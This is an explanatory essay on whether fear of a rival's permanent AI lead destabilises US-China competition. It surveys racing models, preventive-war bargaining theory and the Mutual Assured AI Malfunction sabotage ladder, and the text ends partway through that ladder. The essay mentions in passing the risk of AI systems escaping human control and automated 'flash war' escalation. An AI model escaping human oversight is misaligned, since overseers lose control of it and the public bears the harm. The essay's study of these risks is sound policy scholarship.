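# Does fear of technological eclipse drive instability in AI competition between states?

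## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Fear of technological eclipse is the belief that a rival is about to gain a technological lead that others can never close. It goes further than the ordinary worry about coming second, since a state in second place can usually hope to catch up. Many analysts of international security think the fear itself is dangerous because a government that feels it will take risks it would otherwise refuse, making war or disaster more likely. In recent years they have applied this argument mainly to artificial intelligence (AI) and the competition between the United States and China.

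The claim is that fear of falling permanently behind in AI pushes governments towards dangerous choices. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". If an intelligence service told its government that a rival would have such AI within a year and that nobody could ever catch up afterwards, the government could drop safety tests that slow its own programme. It could also hack the rival's software or destroy its data centres with missiles. Even if it did none of these things, it might rush decisions in a later crisis, such as a territorial dispute, taking an hour over what it would once have debated for a week. But it could also doubt the report, open negotiations, or conclude that it could survive coming second. A test of the claim would need to show whether fear makes the dangerous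 choices more likely, and which ones.

### From belief to action

The "within a year" and the "never" in this example both depend on the idea that AI could speed up its own development. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, including AI research. Once such systems can improve AI, each generation could help build a better one in less time. Writers call the resulting rapid progress an intelligence explosion. If one happened, a lead of a few months might grow into an enormous gap, though analysts dispute whether the gap would last.

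They also disagree about what AGI is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the level of the most competent humans. Two political scientists define it differently in the same collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Karl Mueller includes the capacity for self-improvement in the definition, while James Fearon stretches the term to cover systems that already exist. The choice of definition has practical effects. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants advised a fictional US government on its response to an "AGI". Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was to act, which in turn depended on what they took AGI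 to be.

The causal chain begins with leaders who believe that AI will bring overwhelming power and that whoever has it first will keep it. They also believe this will happen soon, so an option open today may be gone next year. Risks that once looked foolish to them start to look reasonable, because the alternative seems to be permanent inferiority.

The claim depends largely on whether governments expect a rival's lead to be permanent. First-mover advantage, the extra benefit from developing a technology before others, may last only a few months, and a government that expects a short-lived gap has little reason to gamble. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* distinguishes such temporary gains from leads that reinforce themselves, and warns that a state may overreact to a lead that will fade or underrate one that will last.

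The kind of power at stake also matters. Mueller lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect from AGI: military and cyber power that other states cannot resist, defences good enough to stop a nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate an opponent's politics. Most of these fall short against a nuclear-armed state because its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate, which strategists call second-strike capability. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2 percent of China's, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2025) accordingly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. So the leaders of a nuclear state must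 believe that AI will make their deterrent useless before they fear military eclipse.

Even then they may not attack. Mueller points out that a race ends in fighting only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence fails, meaning that they judge an attack worth the likely losses. Writing on AI and stability tends to concentrate on the motive, and readers can easily mistake a good explanation of why a government would be afraid for a prediction of what it would do.

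### Four responses

Acceleration means sacrificing safety, caution or diplomacy to develop AI faster. A larger research budget does not count by itself.

Sabotage is covert or deniable damage to a rival's programme, for instance by cyberattack or through an insider. Preventive attack is the use of force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Mueller deliberately defines preventive attack loosely enough to cover both, from subtle software manipulation to assassination and missile strikes. There is good reason to separate them because, as Mueller discusses, the victim's response depends on how extreme the act is and how easily the victim can trace it. A state might well risk an untraceable hack but be unwilling to bomb a nuclear power. Evidence that governments commit sabotage is therefore poor evidence that they would launch a preventive attack.

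A preemptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes an attack on itself is imminent. Launching missiles because radar seems to show incoming ones is preemptive, whereas destroying a data centre to stop the training of a powerful model is preventive. The distinction matters legally because preemptive war may be lawful, while preventive war usually is not. Writers use the terms loosely, though. In the same collection as Mueller, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage uses "preemptive war" for an attack to keep another state from acquiring an intolerable AI capability, which is prevention under the stricter definition.

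Not every preventive attack comes from fear of eclipse, since a state that already had AGI might strike to keep others from getting it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge war over AGI unlikely overall, but more likely as a leader's attempt to preserve a monopoly than as a rival's attempt to prevent one.

Shortened decision time, or compressed escalation, means that leaders in a crisis have, or believe they have, less time to check facts and consider options. Unlike the other responses, it need not be anybody's policy. It can follow from belief alone, because a leader who thinks time is short will not wait for a second intelligence report. Brundage argues that the balance in AI could change within weeks or months, so the time before a "point of no return" might be very short, or might merely seem so.

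Any of these responses can increase the fear that produced it. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. If a government speeds up its AI programme because it fears falling behind, it gives its rival the same reason to hurry, and each can then cite the other's haste as proof that it was right to worry.

### How the idea reached AI policy

The key phrase, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes this definition and adds the requirement that the holder have an effective counter to every move its opponents could make. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, reconstructs his argument that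 a system that undergoes an intelligence explosion will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that a system with that advantage will determine the fate of the world. The critique also objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way. Without such a definition, it is hard to say how big a gap would be decisive, and governments face the same difficulty when they try to judge whether a rival is close to a decisive advantage.

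Bostrom worried a good deal about what such a machine might do, while others focused on states. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said in 2017 that the leading nation in AI would rule the world. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American security think tank CNAS, objected that falling behind was not the real danger and that talk of an arms race created new dangers. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claims that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years and that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Later in 2024, according to Rendall and colleagues, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *AI Governance to Avoid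 Extinction* (2025) rejects the pursuit of decisive strategic advantage but reports that some key decision makers take it seriously.

RAND, which began its work on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023 according to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, gave more attention to what the losing side might do. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a laboratory announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Mitre warned that nations' perceptions of what AGI could do for the first to have it could become as critical as the technology. By April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, were describing expectations of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover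 advantage" as the driver of an all-out race, and recommending that the United States prepare to ride out the transition. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had taken the opposite approach with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposing that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

### Why a false belief is enough

Leaders act on what they expect, so the facts about AI affect their decisions only as far as they learn and accept them. Mueller writes that the speed of progress towards AGI and the consequences of reaching it matter less for deterrence than what decision makers believe about both. Fearon thinks that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence, and that panic about coming second is therefore unwarranted. Even if he is entirely right, states may be no safer if their leaders believe otherwise. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that unjustified worries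 about a disarming first strike could still make states quick to use force.

Conversely, if a permanent lead really were coming but nobody in government believed it, nobody would act from fear of it. Rendall and colleagues consider this a realistic possibility, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. The newsletter Import AI argues that if belief in powerful AI raises the risk of war, it is not obvious how much advisers should tell governments about it.

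This makes the claim hard to test. Researchers can roughly measure how far apart two AI models are, but it is harder to find out what a head of government privately expects. Public statements are a poor guide, because officials who want a bigger budget have an incentive to sound more frightened than they are.

### Rival explanations

States may rush, sabotage, attack or decide too fast for reasons unrelated to eclipse. Commercial competition is an obvious alternative cause of rushing. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distinguishes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. Brundage documents corner-cutting in the race among companies. External safety tests that companies described in 2025 lasted from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier some firms had held models back for many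 months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a written policy that allowed it to relax safeguards if others did. A firm that fears for its market share will behave this way even if no government has considered the risk of permanent inferiority.

Ordinary rivalry is a better candidate for explaining sabotage and attacks. Great powers spied on and hacked each other long before anyone talked about AGI. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might hit the other's AI sector simply to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. A strike on a data centre would then look like a preventive attack on AI but have a different motive. To distinguish the two, one would need to know whether the attacker would have held back if it had thought the rival's lead was temporary.

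Uncertainty about capabilities is harder to separate from fear of eclipse. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger lies in the period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have. AI capabilities cannot be counted like missiles, because progress lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Uncertainty and fear of eclipse can reinforce each other, since a government that does not know what its rival has may assume the worst. But on Kreps's account, a clear view of the rival's programme should calm a government, whereas if fear of eclipse is the cause, proof that the rival is a year from superintelligence should alarm it further.

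Finally, automation can shorten decision time whatever leaders believe about the future. Brundage describes a "flash war", named by analogy with the stock market's 2010 flash crash, in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do serious harm before people can step in. Automation is not purely a rival explanation to fear, though. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to hasten the automation of warfare, so fear might be what leads states to automate.

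### What different evidence can establish

An ideal test would compare governments that differed only in whether they feared technological eclipse. Nobody can run that test, and every available method falls short of it in some way.

Formal models show what follows from assumptions. In one published by RAND, states decide whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks, such as losing control of the AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by turning on the other even though both would gain from cooperating, and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. This shows that sabotage can be rational for states with those payoffs, but not whether the United States and China have them.

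Historical cases involve real leaders with a great deal to lose, and archives sometimes show what those leaders thought. But the cases are few, and they differ from one another and from AI in many ways at once. They are also a biased sample, because historians write more about wars that broke out than about scares that came to nothing. Evidence of how long technological leads have lasted helps show whether the fear is accurate, but it reveals little about how frightened people behave.

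Experiments come closest to isolating a cause. A researcher can tell a random half of the participants that a rival's lead will be permanent and the other half that it will fade, and then compare their choices. But the participants are rarely heads of government, and their choices have no serious consequences. Wargames use people with more relevant experience but lose some of that control. In the exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that meant bypassing the US government's normal procedures. The claim predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if hawkish people were already more inclined to believe in first-mover advantage. Crisis simulations can show how choices change when time is short, but not whether leaders will actually be short of time.

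State behaviour is the most direct evidence but in some respects the hardest to interpret. Successful sabotage stays secret, and governments that accelerate AI development usually have commercial and military reasons as well as fears. If no state has attacked a rival's AI programme, the claim could be wrong, but it could equally be that no leader yet holds the belief, or that some do and have been deterred.

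## Models of racing: when fear of losing makes haste rational

A government that fears eclipse might speed up its AI programme in a panic or after calm calculation. Game theory models the calm calculation, taking the government's beliefs as given and working out which choice serves it best. It can therefore show whether fear of falling permanently behind justifies haste, and what else the government would have to believe for haste to be rational.

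### Two states and one prize

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a very simple model for RAND. Two countries each decide, once and without knowing the other's decision, whether to run a cautious programme or a hasty one. Haste means taking resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. Four numbers describe the rest:

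- A is what the winner gains.
- B is what the loser gains by adopting the technology once the winner has it.
- x is the chance that a cautious country wins against a hasty one. It is below one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost that both countries bear when AGI arrives if either of them has rushed. It stands for dangers such as a system that escapes human control, new weapons of mass destruction, or conflict between great powers.

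Suppose the rival is cautious. A country that is cautious too can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it rushes, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that haste pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of winning from rushing, multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. If the rival is already rushing, both countries bear c whatever the first one does, so c doesn't affect its choice and rushing is better by the full (0.5 − x)(A − B). When the inequality holds, each country therefore does better by rushing whatever its rival does. The result is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both rush and each ends up worse off by c than if both had been cautious.

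If A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.2 and c = 10, haste adds 0.3 × 80 = 24 to a country's expected payoff and subtracts 10, so both countries rush. If the technology spreads quickly, so that the loser gets 80 instead of 20, haste adds only 0.3 × 20 = 6, which is less than the 10 it subtracts. The table gives one country's expected payoff in each situation.

| | B = 20 (lasting lead) | B = 80 (technology spreads) |
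|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 | 90 |
| It rushes, rival is cautious | 74 | 86 |
| It is cautious, rival rushes | 26 | 74 |
| Both rush | 50 | 80 |

The danger and the advantage of haste are the same in both columns, and only the loser's prospects differ. Fear of eclipse enters the model through those prospects, because a government that thinks a rival's lead will be permanent thinks that B is far below A. Estimating the real gap requires evidence about technological leads, which no model can supply. A rival could in principle shrink the gap by promising to share, but a state that is about to become much stronger has trouble making such a promise believable (the commitment problem).

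But even a badly frightened government may have no reason to rush. If B stays at 20 but haste helps less, so that a cautious country still wins 40 percent of the time, the gain is 0.1 × 80 = 8, and caution is the better reply to a cautious rival. The same is true if x stays at 0.2 but the government puts the shared cost at 25. For fear of eclipse to drive acceleration, then, a government must also believe that cutting corners would make a real difference to who wins and that the resulting danger is tolerable. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials could accept even a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable.

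### Why both may rush anyway

With B at 80, mutual caution becomes stable, since neither country gains by being the only one to rush. But mutual haste also remains stable, because a country that expects its rival to rush gets 80 by rushing and 74 by holding back. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both countries prefer the cautious outcome, but each will choose caution only if it trusts the other to do so.

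If a country thinks its rival will be cautious with probability q, rushing gains it 6 and loses it 10q on average, so it should hold back only if q is above 60 percent. With B at 20, rushing gains it 24, which is more than the 10 it would lose even if it were certain that its rival would be cautious. Diplomacy that builds confidence can therefore work in the first case but not in the second, unless it also changes what the two governments think is at stake.

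Mutual haste is so persistent partly because the model assumes that one hasty country does all the damage and a second adds none. If the second doubled the shared loss from 10 to 20, a country facing a hasty rival would lose an extra 10 to gain 6, and would do better to stay cautious. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this change could alter the game. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the bleakest case, a nearly winner-takes-all race in which the country that waits suffers the same catastrophe as the one that rushes. Waiting then protects nobody, so both deploy too early. Warning governments that AGI could be disastrous may therefore not slow them down unless they also believe that their own restraint would make the disaster less likely.

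### When the choice comes up again

Governments can revise a programme every year, so Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated game. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives and the game ends. If it does not arrive, both countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and choose again.

Caution is easier to sustain if it brings better interim returns than haste, especially when AGI seems far off. With B at 20, rushing against a cautious rival has a net advantage of 14 if AGI arrives. When the chance of arrival is 10 percent a round, interim returns from caution need to be only about 1.6 higher per round to offset that advantage. When the chance is 50 percent, they need to be 14 higher.

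Caution may not earn more than haste, since hasty companies can make good money. In that case the countries can fall back on threats. Under a rule called the grim trigger, both are cautious until one rushes, and then both rush for good. Suppose interim returns are the same whatever anyone does. A country that breaks the agreement gains its advantage of 24 only if AGI arrives in that very round, before the rival can respond, but it brings on the shared loss of 10 no matter when AGI arrives. At a 10 percent chance per round, it expects to gain 2.4 and lose 10, so it keeps the agreement. At 50 percent it expects to gain 12, so it cheats. The break-even point is about 42 percent. In this model, the belief that AGI is imminent does as much harm as the belief that a lead would last.

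A round in this game is the time a rival needs to notice cheating and react. Better monitoring shortens each round, which has the same effect as a more distant AGI. This is one reason Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the usual case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma and objects that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The objection has some force here because the opponent can react, which it cannot do in the one-shot game.

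*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a dynamic model, in which two developers continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced developer gets ahead of safety research, and becomes more likely as that gap grows. When this risk is low, the developers only race. At intermediate levels, both racing and a slower, safer pace can be stable. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because a developer in the lead can reduce the danger by pausing and will want to. In RAND's one-shot game, by contrast, mutual haste remains stable however large c is. Fudenberg and Koh model companies rather than states, though they think their results might apply to the United States and China. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers see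 each other's real capabilities only after a delay, because a cheat can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

### How much safety to give up

Countries in RAND's model are either cautious or hasty. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the report behind a widely cited 2016 article, models competitors that choose how much safety to sacrifice. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is a very pure form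 of the fear of eclipse.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team's safety level is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity is halved, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. As in RAND's model, how bad it is to lose strongly affects how much risk a competitor will accept.

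More surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about their capabilities. In a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, capability matters more than corner-cutting. The risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and about 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the other is weak too. But when the teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong team cuts corners if its rival is close behind.

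Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this conclusion depends on the earlier model's assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model the weaker state sometimes wins, and they call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Open information about capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when the race is very decisive and the states are very hostile. Otherwise openness makes the race safer, because states often discover that they are too far apart for corner-cutting to be worthwhile. In one plotted example, openness becomes riskier than secrecy at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a state tied with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent by lowering its safety by a tenth of the scale.

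The model's examples, such as the missile and space races of the 1950s, cannot test it because they were picked to illustrate it.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, while Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing rivals' capabilities can do the same. These findings are compatible because competitors in the two models can do different things with the information. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they learn only how tempting it is to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's developers can watch each other and respond, so they can also use information to detect cheating.

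### When sabotage is an option

In all of these models, competitors can create danger only by hurrying. In Root's first game, the two countries sabotage each other instead, although cooperation would bring both the most economic growth. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and each makes the competition less stable. Repeated play helps in RAND's games, perhaps because a threat to race faster deters more safely than a threat to do damage. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's games only with the addition of risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.

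Root's model supports the claim about eclipse less strongly than it seems to. In the first game, rivalry alone makes sabotage the dominant choice, before any wonder weapon appears. Fear of a decisive breakthrough then makes matters worse.

### What the models assume

RAND's model assumes two identical countries that hold the same beliefs and know that one of them will win. Several other models allow the countries to differ, as the United States and China do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one state a head start in a race to superintelligence and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They find the pressure to race strongest when the two states are almost level. If the gap is wide, the leader may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races on in the hope of overtaking it. A smaller advantage for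 the winner makes a joint pause easier, as in RAND's model.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a very hostile laggard within reach of the leader will use a risky technology before it has caught up, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up. This model and the previous one therefore have conflicting implications for whether closing the gap between rivals makes them safer. Researchers have begun to study the question in laboratory experiments with human players, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

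Shared beliefs may matter more than equal strength. Suppose, in RAND's model, that one government thinks the loser would get 20 and the other thinks it would get 80. The first government is frightened enough to rush whatever its rival does. The second would rather both were cautious, but it knows its rival will rush and its best reply is to rush too, so one frightened government is enough to start a race. The same goes for beliefs about danger, which do differ. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

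The assumption that AGI will certainly arrive matters less than the assumption that exactly one country will win. If AGI might never arrive, the prize and the shared cost both become less likely, but the comparison between them stays the same. If both countries could reach AGI within weeks of each other, however, the gap between A and B would often be small. And if coming second were better, because a country could copy the winner at low cost, there would be no reason to rush. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility and note that China may be focusing on deploying AI widely while the United States focuses on building the most advanced models.

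A model in which countries rush from fear of losing also leaves out other reasons for rushing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacle to slowing down into impatience for future gains, disregard for the harm a disaster would do to others, and competition with rivals. Only the last relates to fear of eclipse, but a government that sped up for the other two reasons would look the same from outside.

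### Would a faster race be safer?

All these models treat speed as the source of danger. In her collection with colleagues, Kreps reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She worries that the longer the uncertain period before AGI lasts, the greater the risk that a government will misjudge a rival and strike before the rival grows stronger. Her example is the early nuclear age, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the dangerous period. Once developed, AGI might steady relations by helping leaders predict, for instance, how an adversary would interpret a blockade.

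Much of Kreps's argument depends on the assumptions that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can see enough of one another's test results and computing power to follow one another's progress. She admits that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its capabilities while its rival hides them may lose out.

In his chapter, Brundage in effect replies that speed itself is the danger, because researchers cannot yet reliably understand or control the systems they build, and competitors in a hurry will not wait for them to learn how. Writing in 2025, he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The Cold War became fairly stable only after the two sides had spent a long time working out ideas such as mutually assured destruction, investing in diplomacy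 and setting up talks between their armed forces, and Brundage's timetable would leave no time for a similar process.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain a good part of the disagreement. Hurrying could spare the world years of mutual suspicion if AGI is decades away. If it is two years away, there is little suspicion to avoid, and hurrying mostly leaves less time for testing and negotiation. Fudenberg and Koh recount that by September 2026 the head of Anthropic was calling for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that the leaders of several other American AI firms soon agreed.

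The models only partly support Kreps on openness, because in them openness does least to calm governments when their fear of eclipse is strongest. In RAND's model, when the loser can expect 80, clearly seeing that a rival is cautious allows a country to hold back. When the loser can expect only 20, seeing this makes no difference, because rushing is best even against a rival that is certain to be cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness increases the risk in very decisive races between very hostile states.

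But these models do not directly test Kreps's main worry, which is that a war could begin because one government misjudged another's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues study disasters caused by the technology, and Abraham and colleagues include war only as a harm of haste. Kreps could be right that secrecy makes such a war more likely even if Brundage is right that haste causes accidents. Her remedy would still require both speed and openness, but Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make states more secretive.

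## Theories of preventive attack and sabotage

A government that fears eclipse but is not confident of winning a race may try to stop its rival instead. Political scientists studied this motive long before anyone applied the idea to AI, mainly to explain why states go to war when a settlement would leave both better off.

### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that can foresee how a war would probably end should be able to agree on a division that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to. A rising state can offer its declining rival a generous deal now, but once it has grown stronger it can demand better terms, and no court can hold it to the original ones. Because the declining state foresees this, it may fight while its chances are good, even if both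 governments are rational and well informed and would rather have peace. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that several seemingly different causes of war share this mechanism. In each case, power shifts so far and so fast that nothing the rising state can concede now would make up for what its rival will lose later.

A simple version of the argument has two states contesting a prize, such as a territory, that yields 1 a year to whoever holds all of it. For the declining state:

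- p1 is its chance of winning a war this year.
- p2 is its chance of winning a war next year or later.
- c is the cost of war, counted as a loss in every year from the war onwards.
- d is the weight it puts on the future. At d = 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 percent as much as the same gain this year.

If the state fights now, and the winner keeps the prize for good, it can expect p1 − c every year. Weighted and added up over all future years, that comes to (p1 − c)/(1 − d). If it waits, the most it can hope for this year is that its rival hands over the entire prize, worth 1. From next year the stronger rival will concede only enough to keep it from fighting, which is p2 − c a year. So the state attacks if

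(p1 − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d(p2 − c)/(1 − d).

With d = 0.9, c = 0.2 and p1 = 0.6, attacking is worth 0.4/0.1 = 4. If the state expects its chance of winning to fall to p2 = 0.3, waiting is worth 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so it attacks. If it expects a fall only to 0.55, waiting is worth 4.15, so it keeps the peace. The state attacks when it expects p2 to be below about 0.53. An expected drop of about seven percentage points is therefore enough to cause a war, even if the rival would give up a whole year's prize to avoid it.

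A binding promise from the rival would prevent the war. When p2 is 0.3, the rival could offer 0.45 a year forever, which is worth 4.5 to the declining state and leaves 5.5 for the rival. The rival would get only 2 from a war that did equal damage to both states. But both governments know that from next year the rival could keep the peace by offering just 0.1 a year.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the state's chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.3 over six years, by five percentage points a year, it would not attack in any year as long as the rival made large enough concessions along the way. The first year's concessions would have to equal 85 percent of the prize. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous because the whole decline could happen too quickly for concessions to make up the loss.

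Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war. Set c at 0.7 and attacking is worth (0.6 − 0.7)/0.1 = −1. The state would do better to let its rival take the whole prize at once, which is worth 0, so attacking no longer pays however far its chances are about to fall. (The formula needs a correction here. When p2 − c is negative, 0 has to replace it, because a rival cannot take more than everything.)

The correction assumes that a state which submits loses only the prize, but frightened leaders may expect to lose more. Suppose they expect a rival with superintelligence to overthrow or kill them, and value life under its rule at −0.3 a year. Waiting is then worth at most 1 − 9 × 0.3 = −1.7, so attacking, at −1, is again the better choice. The destructiveness of nuclear war therefore restrains leaders only if they would rather submit than fight one, or if they believe, as Fearon does, that AI cannot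 remove the protection their own weapons give them.

### Stopping a monopoly or keeping one

Drawing on the theory of preventive war, Burdette and Demelash judge that a war over AGI is unlikely and that, if one occurred, it would more likely be fought to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. They assume rapid technical progress and examine its effects on international politics, using a set of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and three scenarios for how that pressure might lead to fighting. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the study, considers preventive military action more generally and reaches the same conclusion.

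The bargaining model suggests a possible reason why the leading state would be more likely to attack. A laggard has to act before AGI exists, relying on a forecast of what AGI will do, and against a rival at least as strong as itself. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have become stronger because of it. Suppose AGI has raised its chance of winning a war to 0.9, and it expects this to fall to 0.6 once its rival has AGI too. With c at 0.2, attacking is worth 7 and waiting 4.6. Even with c at its nuclear value of 0.7, attacking is worth 2 and waiting at most 1, so this state might start a war that a weaker one would not. If AGI cannot overcome a nuclear deterrent, the state's chance of winning never gets near 0.9, which is one reason to expect peace whether a state is ahead or behind.

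The monopolist's fear of losing its lead can also increase the laggard's fear of eclipse. A laggard that expects the monopolist to attack any state close to catching up has good reason to think it will stay behind forever.

### Why the case for racing predicts attack

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, responds to people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. It argues that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres and chip factories. They would have to attack before the project succeeded, because a decisive American advantage would leave them unable to deter the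 United States afterwards.

An attacker would risk nuclear retaliation, which might be as bad for it as American superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reply that the attacker could expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war, since the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. In the bargaining model, such an attacker expects to lose something like 0.2 from war, when the actual loss may be 0.7. Their argument therefore establishes a strong motive for attack, but assumptions about rationality cannot settle whether leaders would make this bet.

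They consider three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals have not grasped what superintelligence would mean. In that case they are not racing either, and the main reason for the American project disappears.
- It can hide how far it has got. This would be hard, because rivals can watch energy use, supply chains and the activities of researchers.
- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning. That requires a very close race, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety.

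Espionage makes a lead even harder to hold safely. Rivals who can steal the research keep up, which erases the lead, while rivals who can't steal it have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer joint restraint, and illustrate this with a game they call a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. In RAND's model of a lasting lead, winning alone is far more attractive, and both countries rush whatever they expect of each other. Katzke and Futerman value winning alone at only 2 because they weigh the winner's gains against the risks of war, losing control of the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

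How much a government trusts its rival still matters a good deal. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. They therefore want a verification system that would let each government check that the other was holding back.

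A commentary by LawAI, a think tank, reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about nuclear deterrence. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to strike back, whoever is winning. Either way, the argument for racing is much weaker.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

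Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to attack AI projects that threaten them, but they think the expectation of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring bids for dominance. The possible responses under MAIM form a ladder:

1. Espionage: intelligence services find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage: hackers or insiders quietly spoil the training of a model so that it performs badly.
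3. Open cyberattack: the attacker disables a data centre's cooling or power supply.
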